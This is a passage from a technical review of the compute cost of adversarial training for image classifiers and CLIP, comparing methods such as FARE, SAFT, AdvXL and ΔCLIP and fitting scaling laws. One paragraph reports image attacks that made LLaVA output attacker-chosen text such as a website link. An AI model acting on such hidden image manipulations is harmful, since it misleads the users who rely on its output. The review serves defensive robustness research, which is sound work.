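| FARE, ε = 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, ε = 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

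TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. On the other datasets, FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA, whether both trained with a bound of 2/255 or 4/255. FARE's robustness on those datasets matched TeCoA's at 4/255 but was 6.5 points lower at 2/255.

FARE changes CLIP's embeddings so little that its network can replace the original CLIP in LLaVA without retraining the rest of the system. Schlarmann and colleagues ran attacks of 10,000 steps at 4/255 to make LLaVA output text of the attacker's choice, such as a link to a website. The attacks succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original CLIP and in none against a TeCoA or FARE network trained at 4/255. One fine-tuning run can therefore protect many systems against altered images, but it does not protect them against malicious text.

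### What fine-tuning CLIP costs

CLIP was originally trained for 32 epochs on 400 million images, which is 12.8 billion images counting repeats. FARE fine-tunes it for two epochs on ImageNet, which is about 2.6 million images, or about 5,000 times fewer. Each image takes 24F with FARE instead of 3F, so by this count fine-tuning the image network takes about 0.16% of the compute originally used to train it. The K+1 rule gives the published figure of 0.2%.

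A short run may need a stronger attack than a long one. Schlarmann and colleagues note that two or three steps are enough in 300-epoch ImageNet training, but they used ten to make up for their short fine-tuning. The original TeCoA recipe used ten epochs with two steps at ε = 1/255. On the smaller ViT-B/32, Schlarmann and colleagues' recipe of two epochs with ten steps raised ImageNet accuracy under attack from 35.8% to 53.2%, and clean accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3%. Both recipes take 20 attack steps per image over the whole run, but the shorter one makes fewer weight updates, so it needs 46F per batch over all epochs instead of 70F. The recipes also used different optimisers, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gain.

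Waseda and colleagues report training times for QT-AFT, their variant of FARE that adds detailed image captions to the loss. Two epochs on ImageNet took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU for ViT-B/16 (10 GPU-hours) and about six days on four A100s for ViT-L/14 (576 GPU-hours). ViT-L/14 needs only about five times as much arithmetic per image, so most of the 58-fold difference must come from something else, such as less efficient use of the GPUs.

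Generating the captions took another 480 GPU-hours, 48 times as long as training the smaller network. With ViT-B/16, QT-AFT's average accuracy under attack on 16 other datasets was 25.8%, compared with 22.4% for FARE. Captions from a smaller model took 72 GPU-hours to generate and gave 25.5%. With ViT-L/14, the captions raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered accuracy under attack from 25.5% to 24.7%. The captions can be reused across many training runs, but the compute needed to generate them is hard to justify for a single run on the smaller network.

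The choice of loss hardly affects training time. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods trained on COCO, a smaller dataset with human-written captions. Their times per batch differed by less than 8%, because the same ten attack steps take up most of the time in all four. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 ranged from 16.5% for TeCoA to 23.0% for the paper's own method, DAFT, which also uses captions. FARE reached 21.6%.

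### Updating only a few weights

Fine-tuning can also leave most of the weights unchanged. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze each weight matrix and add the product of two thin matrices to it. Training updates only the thin matrices, so the optimiser stores gradients and running averages for a few per cent as many parameters as in full fine-tuning.

Freezing weights saves memory but almost no arithmetic. The attack's backward pass must go through every layer to reach the pixels, whether or not that layer's weights are frozen, so each attack step still takes 2F. At best, freezing avoids computing the weights' gradients in the final update, which saves about F out of 23F.

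Wang, Ding and Wang propose SAFT, which updates a small set of the original weights instead of adding new ones. It runs one epoch of adversarial training, adds up the absolute gradients of each weight, and then trains only the 5% of weights with the largest totals. In their vision transformer, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting these weights to zero after training lowered accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it to 39.5%.

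They compared the methods on ViT-B, with 85 million weights, starting from ordinary ImageNet training. Memory and time are for CIFAR-10, and the accuracies are under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Weights updated | Peak memory | Seconds per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.55 GiB | 1.12 | 41.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% |
| LoRA, 4.7 million | 6.13 GiB | 1.63 | 38.6% | 19.8% | 4.9% |
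| SAFT, 3.1 million | 5.58 GiB | 1.11 | 41.6% | 21.8% | 14.3% |

LoRA was 46% slower than full fine-tuning, probably because every pass also goes through the adapters. SAFT took the same time per batch as full fine-tuning, since it computes all the gradients and discards most of them. Its selection epoch adds 2.5% to a 40-epoch run. SAFT reduced peak memory by 15%, and the saving should matter more for larger networks, where weights and optimiser data take up a bigger share of memory.

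SAFT's small lead over full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 didn't hold for two other transformers. It trailed full fine-tuning by 2.1 points on a smaller transformer and by 2.7 points on Swin-B, which has a different design, but beat LoRA by more than 3 points on both. On the convolutional ResNet-50, SAFT was again slightly ahead of full fine-tuning, with 49.3% accuracy against 49.0% under 20-step PGD.

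### Lost abilities and the starting model

On some datasets, CLIP loses much more accuracy than the averages suggest. After FARE training at 4/255, accuracy on clean images fell from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite photographs. With TeCoA, accuracy on cars fell to 37.9%. *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which instead trains CLIP on attacked images from the start, reports that fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers, by about 50 points with TeCoA and 45 with FARE. It attributes these losses to the narrow range of images in ImageNet.

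Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate preserves more of the model's clean accuracy but makes it less robust. Schlarmann and colleagues tried a tenfold higher learning rate for FARE on ViT-B/32 but kept the lower one. The higher rate raised ImageNet accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2% but reduced clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%.

The result also depends on the starting model. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned a second ResNet-50 whose ordinary training had used about a billion additional images. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 50.5%, compared with 43.0% for the standard ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy was 5 points higher. Fine-tuning took 32 hours in both cases, but this excludes the much larger computation used to train the better starting model.

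### Robustness at matched settings

The ImageNet results of Jeddi and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison with adversarial training from scratch, because both runs used ResNet-50 and the same perturbation bound. Fine-tuning took about a ninth of the time, not counting the ordinary training, and its robust accuracy was 2 points lower and its clean accuracy 1.5 points higher than with training from scratch.

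The gap may be larger at 8/255. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B reached 41.2% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while Pan and Yao's much smaller ResNet-18, trained from scratch with PGD, reached 44.3% without weight averaging and 50.5% with it. The networks and training schedules differ too much to attribute this gap to fine-tuning alone. All of SAFT's runs start from the same ordinary trained model, so its comparison with "full" adversarial training doesn't show whether fine-tuning is worse than training from scratch. A fair test would train one architecture from random initialization and from an ordinary trained model, count the ordinary training epochs in the compute budget and attack both networks with AutoAttack.

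## Adversarial training on ImageNet and on billions of images

The most robust ImageNet classifier published so far appears to be the largest AdvXL model, which processed more than five billion images in training, nearly all of them shrunk to 84×84 pixels. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that it labelled 71.0% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, 11.4 points more than the previous best. Most of the improvement came from more data and longer training, and very little from stronger attacks.

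### How the costs multiply

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes every patch through the same weights. Each patch needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a full training run takes roughly

$$C \approx 2\,N\,P\,S\,(2K+3)$$

operations, where N is the number of weights, P the number of patches per image, S the number of images seen (counting repeats) and K the number of attack steps. The formula leaves out the comparisons between patches, which add a few per cent at these sizes. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples P.

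Because the factors that determine training compute multiply, an attack that is practical on CIFAR-10 can require too much compute on larger datasets. A ViT-B/16 has 87 million weights and splits a 224×224 image into 196 patches. Training it on ImageNet for 300 epochs with two attack steps takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training a network with a billion weights that processes five billion images of the same size during training takes about 150 times as many.

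### A strong ImageNet recipe

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, took networks that had already had ordinary training on ImageNet and trained them further with two or three attack steps at ε = 4/255. They also augmented the data heavily by blending images, pasting parts of one into another and erasing patches. The table shows their results for ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network. The arithmetic is the number of epochs multiplied by (2K + 3)F and excludes the ordinary training.

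| Training | Arithmetic | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs, 2 steps | 350F | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Ordinary trained weights | 350F | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Ordinary trained weights, heavy augmentation | 350F | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| The same with 1 step | 250F | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| The same with 2 steps, 300 epochs | 2,100F | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| The same with 3 steps, 300 epochs | 2,700F | 72.7% | 50.2% |

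Better starting weights and augmentation added almost 10 points of robust accuracy without any extra attack computation, while the next 2.7 points took nearly eight times the arithmetic. The starting weights and augmentation also depend on each other, because training with heavy augmentation from random weights failed.

To get the starting weights, Singh and colleagues ran 100 more epochs of ordinary training from downloaded weights, because they had changed the network's first layers. Those epochs take another 300F, nearly as much compute as the 50 epochs of adversarial training.

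The new first layers, called a convolutional stem, process overlapping regions of the image instead of separate patches and add about 3% to ConvNeXt-T's arithmetic. After 300 epochs, they raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only about one percentage point. But accuracy rose from 38.0% to 48.4% under attacks that training never used, which limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation.

Larger networks also gained little from extra training. ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million weights, reached 54.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 50 epochs and 56.1% after 250. Training with three attack steps instead of two raised accuracy by 0.1 points but required 29% more arithmetic. Testing the two-step, 250-epoch network on 256×256 images instead of 224×224 raised robust accuracy to 57.3% without further training, though each prediction took about 30% more computation.

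Singh and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-B that was already robust at ε = 4/255 and trained it for 25 more epochs at 8/255. It reached 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% for a transformer that an earlier group had trained from scratch at 8/255 for 110 epochs. Starting from a network that is robust at a smaller bound can therefore save much of the training needed at a larger one.

Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 A100 GPU-hours for the whole project. They ran eight GPUs at a time, so this equals about 104 days of continuous use.

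### AdvXL: small images first

AdvXL trains mostly on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on larger images with stronger attacks. Its largest model is ViT-g/14, a transformer with about a billion weights that divides each image into patches of 14×14 pixels.

The first stage uses DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images with captions. These images have no class labels, so AdvXL uses a text network from an earlier CLIP-style model, with its weights fixed, and trains the image network to match each attacked image with its own caption. The 5.12 billion samples amount to about four passes through the collection. The later stages train on ImageNet for about 30 epochs at 224 pixels and 5 at 336.

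| Image width | Images seen | Patches per image | Patches in total | Attack steps | Share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 5.12 billion | 36 | 184.3 billion | 2 | 91% |
| 224 | 38.4 million | 256 | 9.8 billion | 3 | 6% |
| 336 | 6.4 million | 576 | 3.7 billion | 3 | 2% |

The total is 198 billion patches. Training on the same number of images at 224 pixels throughout would take 1,322 billion, or 6.7 times as many. Also using three attack steps throughout would take 8.4 times the computation of the actual run. Wang and colleagues report a saving of about 20 times. This count gives a similar figure, 19 times, when the comparison is a run with every image at 336 pixels and three attack steps.

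They trained only against per-pixel perturbations but also tested two other kinds of bound. One limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation to 2, and the other limits the sum of all pixel changes to 75, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations, as they count them:

| Network | Compute | Clean | Per pixel, 4/255 | Euclidean, 2 | Sum, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
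| Swin-L, ImageNet only | 4.0 | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, ImageNet only, tested at 336 pixels | 1.8 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Compared with ViT-H, ViT-g took 60% more compute for 1.2 points of robust accuracy and no gain in clean accuracy.

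Wang and colleagues describe the compute of the ViT-g run as about 15 times that of the previous best, Swin-L, but the ratio is probably closer to 12. They list a compute of 4.0 for both Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L trained on 384 million images with three attack steps. However, their figure of 1.8 for nearly the same ConvNeXt-L on 128 million images implies about 5.4 for the longer run. Swin-L trained on the same number of images with the same number of steps, and takes about as much arithmetic per image, so its figure should probably also be about 5.4.

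They also count only K + 1 forward passes per image in their compute figures and treat a multiplication and an addition as one operation. The formula above gives about 2.9 × 10²¹ for ViT-g, close to the compute Bartoldson and colleagues used to train their most robust CIFAR-10 network.

### What the weak first stage loses

Smaller experiments on ViT-B/16, using only ImageNet, show how much the shortcuts cost. All the runs in this table pre-trained for 200 epochs with one attack step and ended with 20 epochs at 224 pixels with three:

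| Images in the first stage | Patches kept | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 100% | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160 pixels | about 50% | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 25% | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| One block of the image | 25% | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random patches | 25% | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the image keeps its overall content, which probably explains why it works better than discarding patches. Without the short final stage, the network pre-trained at 112 pixels reached only 39.3% accuracy under attack. Using the same compute for more pre-training instead gave much worse results.

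Stronger attacks improved robust accuracy only in the final stage of training. Increasing the number of attack steps from one to three in that stage raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. The same change in pre-training left robust accuracy at 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

### Data, model size and attack

Wang and colleagues then scaled up in several steps, always with one attack step in pre-training and three in fine-tuning. Each row below changes the run in the row above it:

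| Change | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 256 million images seen in pre-training | 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.0% | – |
| Larger network, ViT-L/16 | 1.7 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-21K added (13 million images) | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% | 1.1 |
| Longer pre-training, 789 million images seen | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 2.2 |
| Larger network, ViT-H/14, on smaller images | 6.3 | 79.0% | 60.5% | 2.2 |
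| DataComp-1B, 5.12 billion images seen | 26.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% | 7.7 |

Along this path, new data and longer training account for 11 of the 15.2 points and larger networks for about 4. The last step changes both the data and the length of training, so it doesn't separate their effects. The order of the changes also matters, because the larger network helped only once there was more data. On ImageNet alone, ViT-H was slightly less robust than ViT-L (54.8% against 55.0%), even though its pre-training used a stronger attack.

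Extra images may improve robustness only if they are used in the adversarial training itself. When Singh and colleagues started from networks whose ordinary training had included ImageNet-21K, robust accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in either direction. Jeddi and colleagues, however, gained robustness by starting from a model trained on far more images, though they used a different network and a much shorter adversarial run.

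### Training CLIP adversarially from the start

*Double Visual Defense* applies a similar schedule to CLIP itself. Its model, ΔCLIP, learns to match attacked images with their captions, using DataComp-1B and an equal mix of original and machine-written captions. The text network trains on clean data beforehand and then stays fixed. The image network is ViT-H/14, and training has three stages:

| Image width | Images seen | Attack steps | Bound | Share of arithmetic |
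|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 | 54% |
| 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 | 28% |
| 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 | 19% |

ΔCLIP thus spends almost half of its arithmetic on the later stages, compared with less than a tenth for AdvXL.

The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, which has 512 processor cores on 256 chips, so it used roughly 43,000 chip-hours. By the formula above, training the image network took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, close to the figure for the image network in the ordinary training of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP. ΔCLIP's image network is twice as large and its training included the attack, but OpenAI's model processed more than twice as many images, at a larger size of 224 pixels, which roughly offset the difference. Fine-tuning the original CLIP on ImageNet with FARE takes less than 1/500 as many operations as training ΔCLIP.

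The table compares zero-shot accuracy, with attacks at 4/255. TeCoA and FARE are the versions fine-tuned at the same bound.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked | Satellite photographs, clean | Satellite photographs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% | 61.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% | 22.5% | 6.5% |
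| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP beat TeCoA by 17.5 points on attacked ImageNet photographs, although only TeCoA had trained on ImageNet. ΔCLIP also kept nearly all of its accuracy under attack when classifying car models, but it was the least robust of the three on satellite photographs.

ΔCLIP also uses a larger network, larger images and different training data, so these gains don't come only from starting adversarial training early. An ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, another web collection, labelled 89.6% of the clean car photographs correctly, so much of ΔCLIP's lead there may come from the data. *Double Visual Defense* doesn't compare ΔCLIP with an ordinary CLIP model of the same size fine-tuned on DataComp-1B, which would be a fairer comparison.

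The paper also trained the LLaVA chatbot on images altered to make it predict the wrong next word. The training took about 1.5 days on 32 A5000 GPUs, or 1,150 GPU-hours. Starting from ΔCLIP, this training raised accuracy on questions about images attacked at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training on top of the original CLIP made the model collapse.

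Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, likewise found that adversarial training of a chatbot helps only if its image network is already robust. They conclude that pre-training on attacked images with captions matters more than scale alone. But the robust networks they compared that had no caption training were trained only on ImageNet, which has about a thousandth as many different images as AdvXL's training data, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of captions from that of scale.

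### Who trains at this scale

Few groups have followed AdvXL. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, the main public ranking. None was newer than 2024, and 29 used no data beyond ImageNet. The top-ranked model, a Swin-L, has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy. The largest AdvXL model, which isn't on the list, has about 9 points higher robust accuracy.

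The leading Swin-L uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the features of an already adversarially trained network. This adds almost no training compute, but part of the measured robustness may be an artefact of the test. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 75.3% under standard AutoAttack and 73.1% under an attack adapted to the method.

More recent research mostly reuses existing networks or trains smaller ones:

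- *EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a training toolkit, notes a shortage of robust ImageNet models to download.
- *Generalist++* (2025) blames the computational cost for the small number of large-scale studies. Its own ImageNet runs use ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, with three attack steps instead of ten.
- *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet rather than on web data.
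- *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four classifiers, the largest being ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, all trained on ImageNet with three-step PGD.

A university group with eight good processors can train a competitive ImageNet model, especially if it starts from downloaded weights and stops after 50 epochs. In 2018, Xie and colleagues used 128 processors. Training on billions of images takes thousands of processor-days, according to Wang and colleagues, whose university team relied on computing donated by Google and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The ΔCLIP team included researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory. Groups without such support can still build on the results, as Malik and colleagues did by putting AdvXL's image networks into LLaVA instead of training their own.

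## Dividing a fixed compute budget between attack steps, data and model size

With a fixed compute budget, every extra attack step means fewer training images or a smaller network. Bartoldson and colleagues used 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, all with ten attack steps, to find the best balance between images and network size. A network chosen with their formulas was a third the size of the previous record holder, took the same compute to train and had about a point higher robust accuracy. The best number of attack steps for a given budget is much less certain, although several methods save compute by starting with a weak attack and strengthening it during training.

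### The trade-off

Training compute, C, is roughly the compute of a forward pass on one image, times the number of images seen, D, times 2K + 3, where K is the number of attack steps. Going from two attack steps to ten raises 2K + 3 from 7 to 23, so the same network can train on less than a third as many images with the same budget. Dividing the budget well requires knowing how much robustness each factor adds.

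### A scaling law for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They used nearly every image only once. The images came from seven versions of image generators. Their FID, a statistical distance from real images that would be 0 for a perfect set, ranged from 1.65 to 35.5.

They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images, where N is the number of weights:

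$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Lower-quality images raise this floor and reduce B', so adding more of them helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula's main constants to 40 runs on the best images, and the effect of image quality to runs on three other datasets. The formula then predicted the losses on two datasets that it hadn't been fitted to. It worked poorly for the worst images, so they also built a more complicated version that covers all seven datasets and gives similar recommendations.

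### The best network and dataset for a budget

Training these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The attack and the TRADES loss increase the count by a factor of 9. Convolutional layers increase it by a further factor of about 145 because they apply each weight at many positions in the image.

Fixing the budget fixes the product of N and D. Substituting D = C/(7822N) into the loss and setting the derivative to zero gives

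$$\frac{0.24\times 6.69}{N^{0.24}} = \frac{0.23\,B'}{D^{0.23}}$$

At the optimum, the loss from limited network size is therefore about equal to the loss from limited data. Solving for N and D gives

$$N^* \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.52}$$

With ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.0 times larger and the dataset 3.3 times larger. This near-equal growth resembles the Chinchilla result for ordinary language models.

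Data quality can change the best split of compute between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the exponents without the formula, by picking the best run at each level of compute. With good images, they got 0.56 for network size and 0.43 for the amount of data, but with the worst images they got 0.73 and 0.27. More bad images add little, so it is better to use the compute for a larger network.

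Returns diminish quickly in every case. With the fitted constants, the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.12, so halving it takes roughly 370 times the compute.

### Smaller networks trained on more images

The previous record-holding network had 267 million weights and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to the scaling laws, it was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less training compute and a network that needs 70% less compute per prediction. They then used the full compute budget of the earlier run to train a network with 79 million weights, which was small enough to allow training on more than three times as many images. This network reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.1% on clean images.

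Their largest network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, including some repeats. It reached 73.7%, a record at the time. Most of these runs mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones, but a run on 300 million synthetic images alone still reached 71.7%.

Halving the network from its optimal size raises the training compute needed to reach the same loss by about 10%. The smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images, but each image takes about half the compute. Anyone who plans to use the network heavily would probably accept the extra training, because a smaller network also takes less compute to run.

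These budgets cover the training loop but not the compute used to generate the images. The law also assumes that new images are available. Someone with only the 50,000 original images can't follow the recommendation to increase D, because the network learns less from a repeated image than from a new one.

### The estimate of 10³⁰ operations

To translate losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs:

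$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.26 - 0.75\,L$$

Accuracy here is measured under a 40-step PGD attack, which gives results about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack. Even with infinite compute, accuracy would be limited to about 84% with synthetic images as good as the best in the study, and to about 90% with perfect images.

People also scored about 90%. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Their average accuracy on the full test set was 90.5%, assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly. Many of their errors were on images where the attack had changed what the image showed, for example by giving a horse the features of a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid for such reasons. Without these, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%,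 so invalid test images account for part of the apparent ceiling.

They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This assumes an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images and no change in the training method. The estimate is also a very long extrapolation, to about 700 million times the compute of their largest run.

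The estimate depends heavily on the target when the target is close to a ceiling. The fitted constants give about 89% at 10³⁰ operations, but 88% at roughly 10²⁸. The estimate mainly suggests that scaling this method alone won't solve the problem.

### Lower returns in a second study

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found even lower returns. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of four sizes, two activation functions, two losses, five numbers of attack steps (1, 2, 5, 7 and 10), two training lengths, and either no synthetic images or a million of them. They then took the most robust run at each level of compute and fitted

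$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

By this formula, ten times the compute raises an accuracy of 60% by only about 1.4 points. Electricity use rises almost in proportion to compute. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra compute improves robustness much less than it improves ordinary accuracy, but they take the rate for ordinary training from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same networks.

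The law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of 3 to 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations. The main difference from the 320 runs is probably how the extra compute was used. Those runs used it for larger networks, more attack steps and up to 400 epochs on at most a million extra images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues added new images with every increase in compute. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that runs with synthetic images gained more from compute than those without.

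Their networks also fell short of published results. One run copied an earlier group's recipe but reached 59.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, where that group had reported 63.6%, and they couldn't find the cause. An undetected problem in the training code could also have lowered the gains from scale.

To see which choices mattered, they trained a simple model to predict each network's robust accuracy from its settings. It relied most on the use of synthetic images, the loss and the network's size. The number of attack steps mattered less, although it ranged from one to ten.

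### Scaling in text classifiers

Larger networks can also need fewer attacked examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, adversarially trained as text classifiers. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness in spam detection, but they needed more compute because each example took more arithmetic.

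Canale (2026) reanalysed these data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that the compute needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew as N to the power of 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would then need four times the compute and about 40% as many examples. The training recipe varied with model size, which may have affected the exponent. All these runs started from trained models, so they provide little evidence about how to divide a budget when training from scratch.

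### How much an attack step has to add

The fitted law can at least show how much robustness a weaker attack can lose and still be worthwhile. With the TRADES loss, a batch with K attack steps takes (2K + 7)F, so cutting the attack from ten steps to five lowers the total from 27F to 17F, and cutting it to one step lowers the total to 9F. The table gives the best network and dataset for ten steps, then the accuracy that using the saved compute for a larger network and more images would add. The figures follow from the published constants for the best synthetic images.

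| Compute | Weights | Images | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain from 5 steps instead of 10 | Gain from 1 step instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 7 million | 19 million | 60% | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 10¹⁹ | 21 million | 61 million | 66% | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 10²⁰ | 65 million | 197 million | 70% | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 10²¹ | 200 million | 640 million | 73% | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

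Simply shortening a PGD attack seems to reduce accuracy by more than this. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, going from ten steps to five lowered accuracy under PGD by 3.5 points. *TAET* (2025) reports a larger drop on data where some classes have far fewer images than others. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 31.2% with ten steps to 19.8% with five, while the time per epoch fell from 85 seconds to 54.

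Improved single-step methods are more promising. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, LIET was within half a point of PGD. If it stayed that close with larger networks and hundreds of millions of images, it would be the better choice at every budget in the table. This is a large assumption, because the benchmark used a small network and no extra images, and the scaling constants might differ for a single-step attack.

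Weak attacks may be enough for most of a training run but not for the end of it. In the AdvXL experiments, increasing the number of attack steps from one to three improved robust accuracy only when it was done in the final stage.

### Amata and gradually stronger attacks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, increase the number of attack steps steadily over the whole run. In epoch t of T, the attack uses

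$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max}-K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

where α is the step size and τ is constant. The attack therefore starts with a few large steps and ends with many small ones, but a pixel can always move the same total distance. On CIFAR-10, K rose from 2 to 10 and the step size fell from 10/255 to 2/255.

The idea is that a network early in training is still learning basic features and doesn't need accurate adversarial examples. Plots of the loss around an image also showed that the surface gets steeper later in training, so large steps can miss the peak.

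Ye and colleagues justify the schedule by treating it as a problem in optimal control, the theory behind YOPO. The controls are the number and size of the attack steps, and the aim is to minimise the final adversarial loss plus a penalty for every step. They solve this problem exactly for a toy loss with one weight and one input. The toy loss curves more sharply as the weight approaches its best value, and the best K rises steadily before levelling off. They chose a loss that curves this way, so the result explains the schedule but doesn't show that it is the best one for a real network.

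On CIFAR-10, they trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. The CW attack in the table tries to make a wrong label's score exceed the correct one's:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Robust, CW | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 35 |
| PGD-2 | 90.2% | 31.7% | 13.4% | 115 |
| PGD-10 | 85.3% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 385 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 89.3% | 41.3% | 41.2% | 243 |
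| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 85.5% | 47.6% | 52.9% | 238 |

Amata matched PGD-10 in 62% of the time, which is close to what counting passes predicts for an average of about six steps. The comparison doesn't include a run with six steps throughout, which would have taken about as long, so the table can't show how much of the benefit comes from the schedule.

On MNIST, Amata's schedule of 5 to 40 attack steps took 698 seconds and reached 91.5% robust accuracy. Training with a fixed 20-step attack took 567 seconds and reached 85.2%, while a fixed 40-step attack took 1,086 seconds and reached 90.6%. A fixed attack could use about 25 steps in Amata's training time, so the schedule seems to use the same compute better, at least on MNIST.

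Amata can also be combined with other fast methods, such as free training. On ImageNet, Ye and colleagues raised the number of free-training replays from two to four during the run. This reached 30% robust accuracy in 948 minutes, while free training with four replays throughout took 1,318 minutes. After 22 epochs, the combination was 0.3 points less robust and 0.9 points less accurate on clean images than free training alone.

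The tests on CIFAR-10 were probably too weak. CW is normally at least about as strong as PGD, but here the PGD-10 and Amata networks scored 4 to 5 points higher against CW than against PGD. AutoAttack results for Amata would be more convincing, but none seem to exist.

### DEAT and attacks that respond to training

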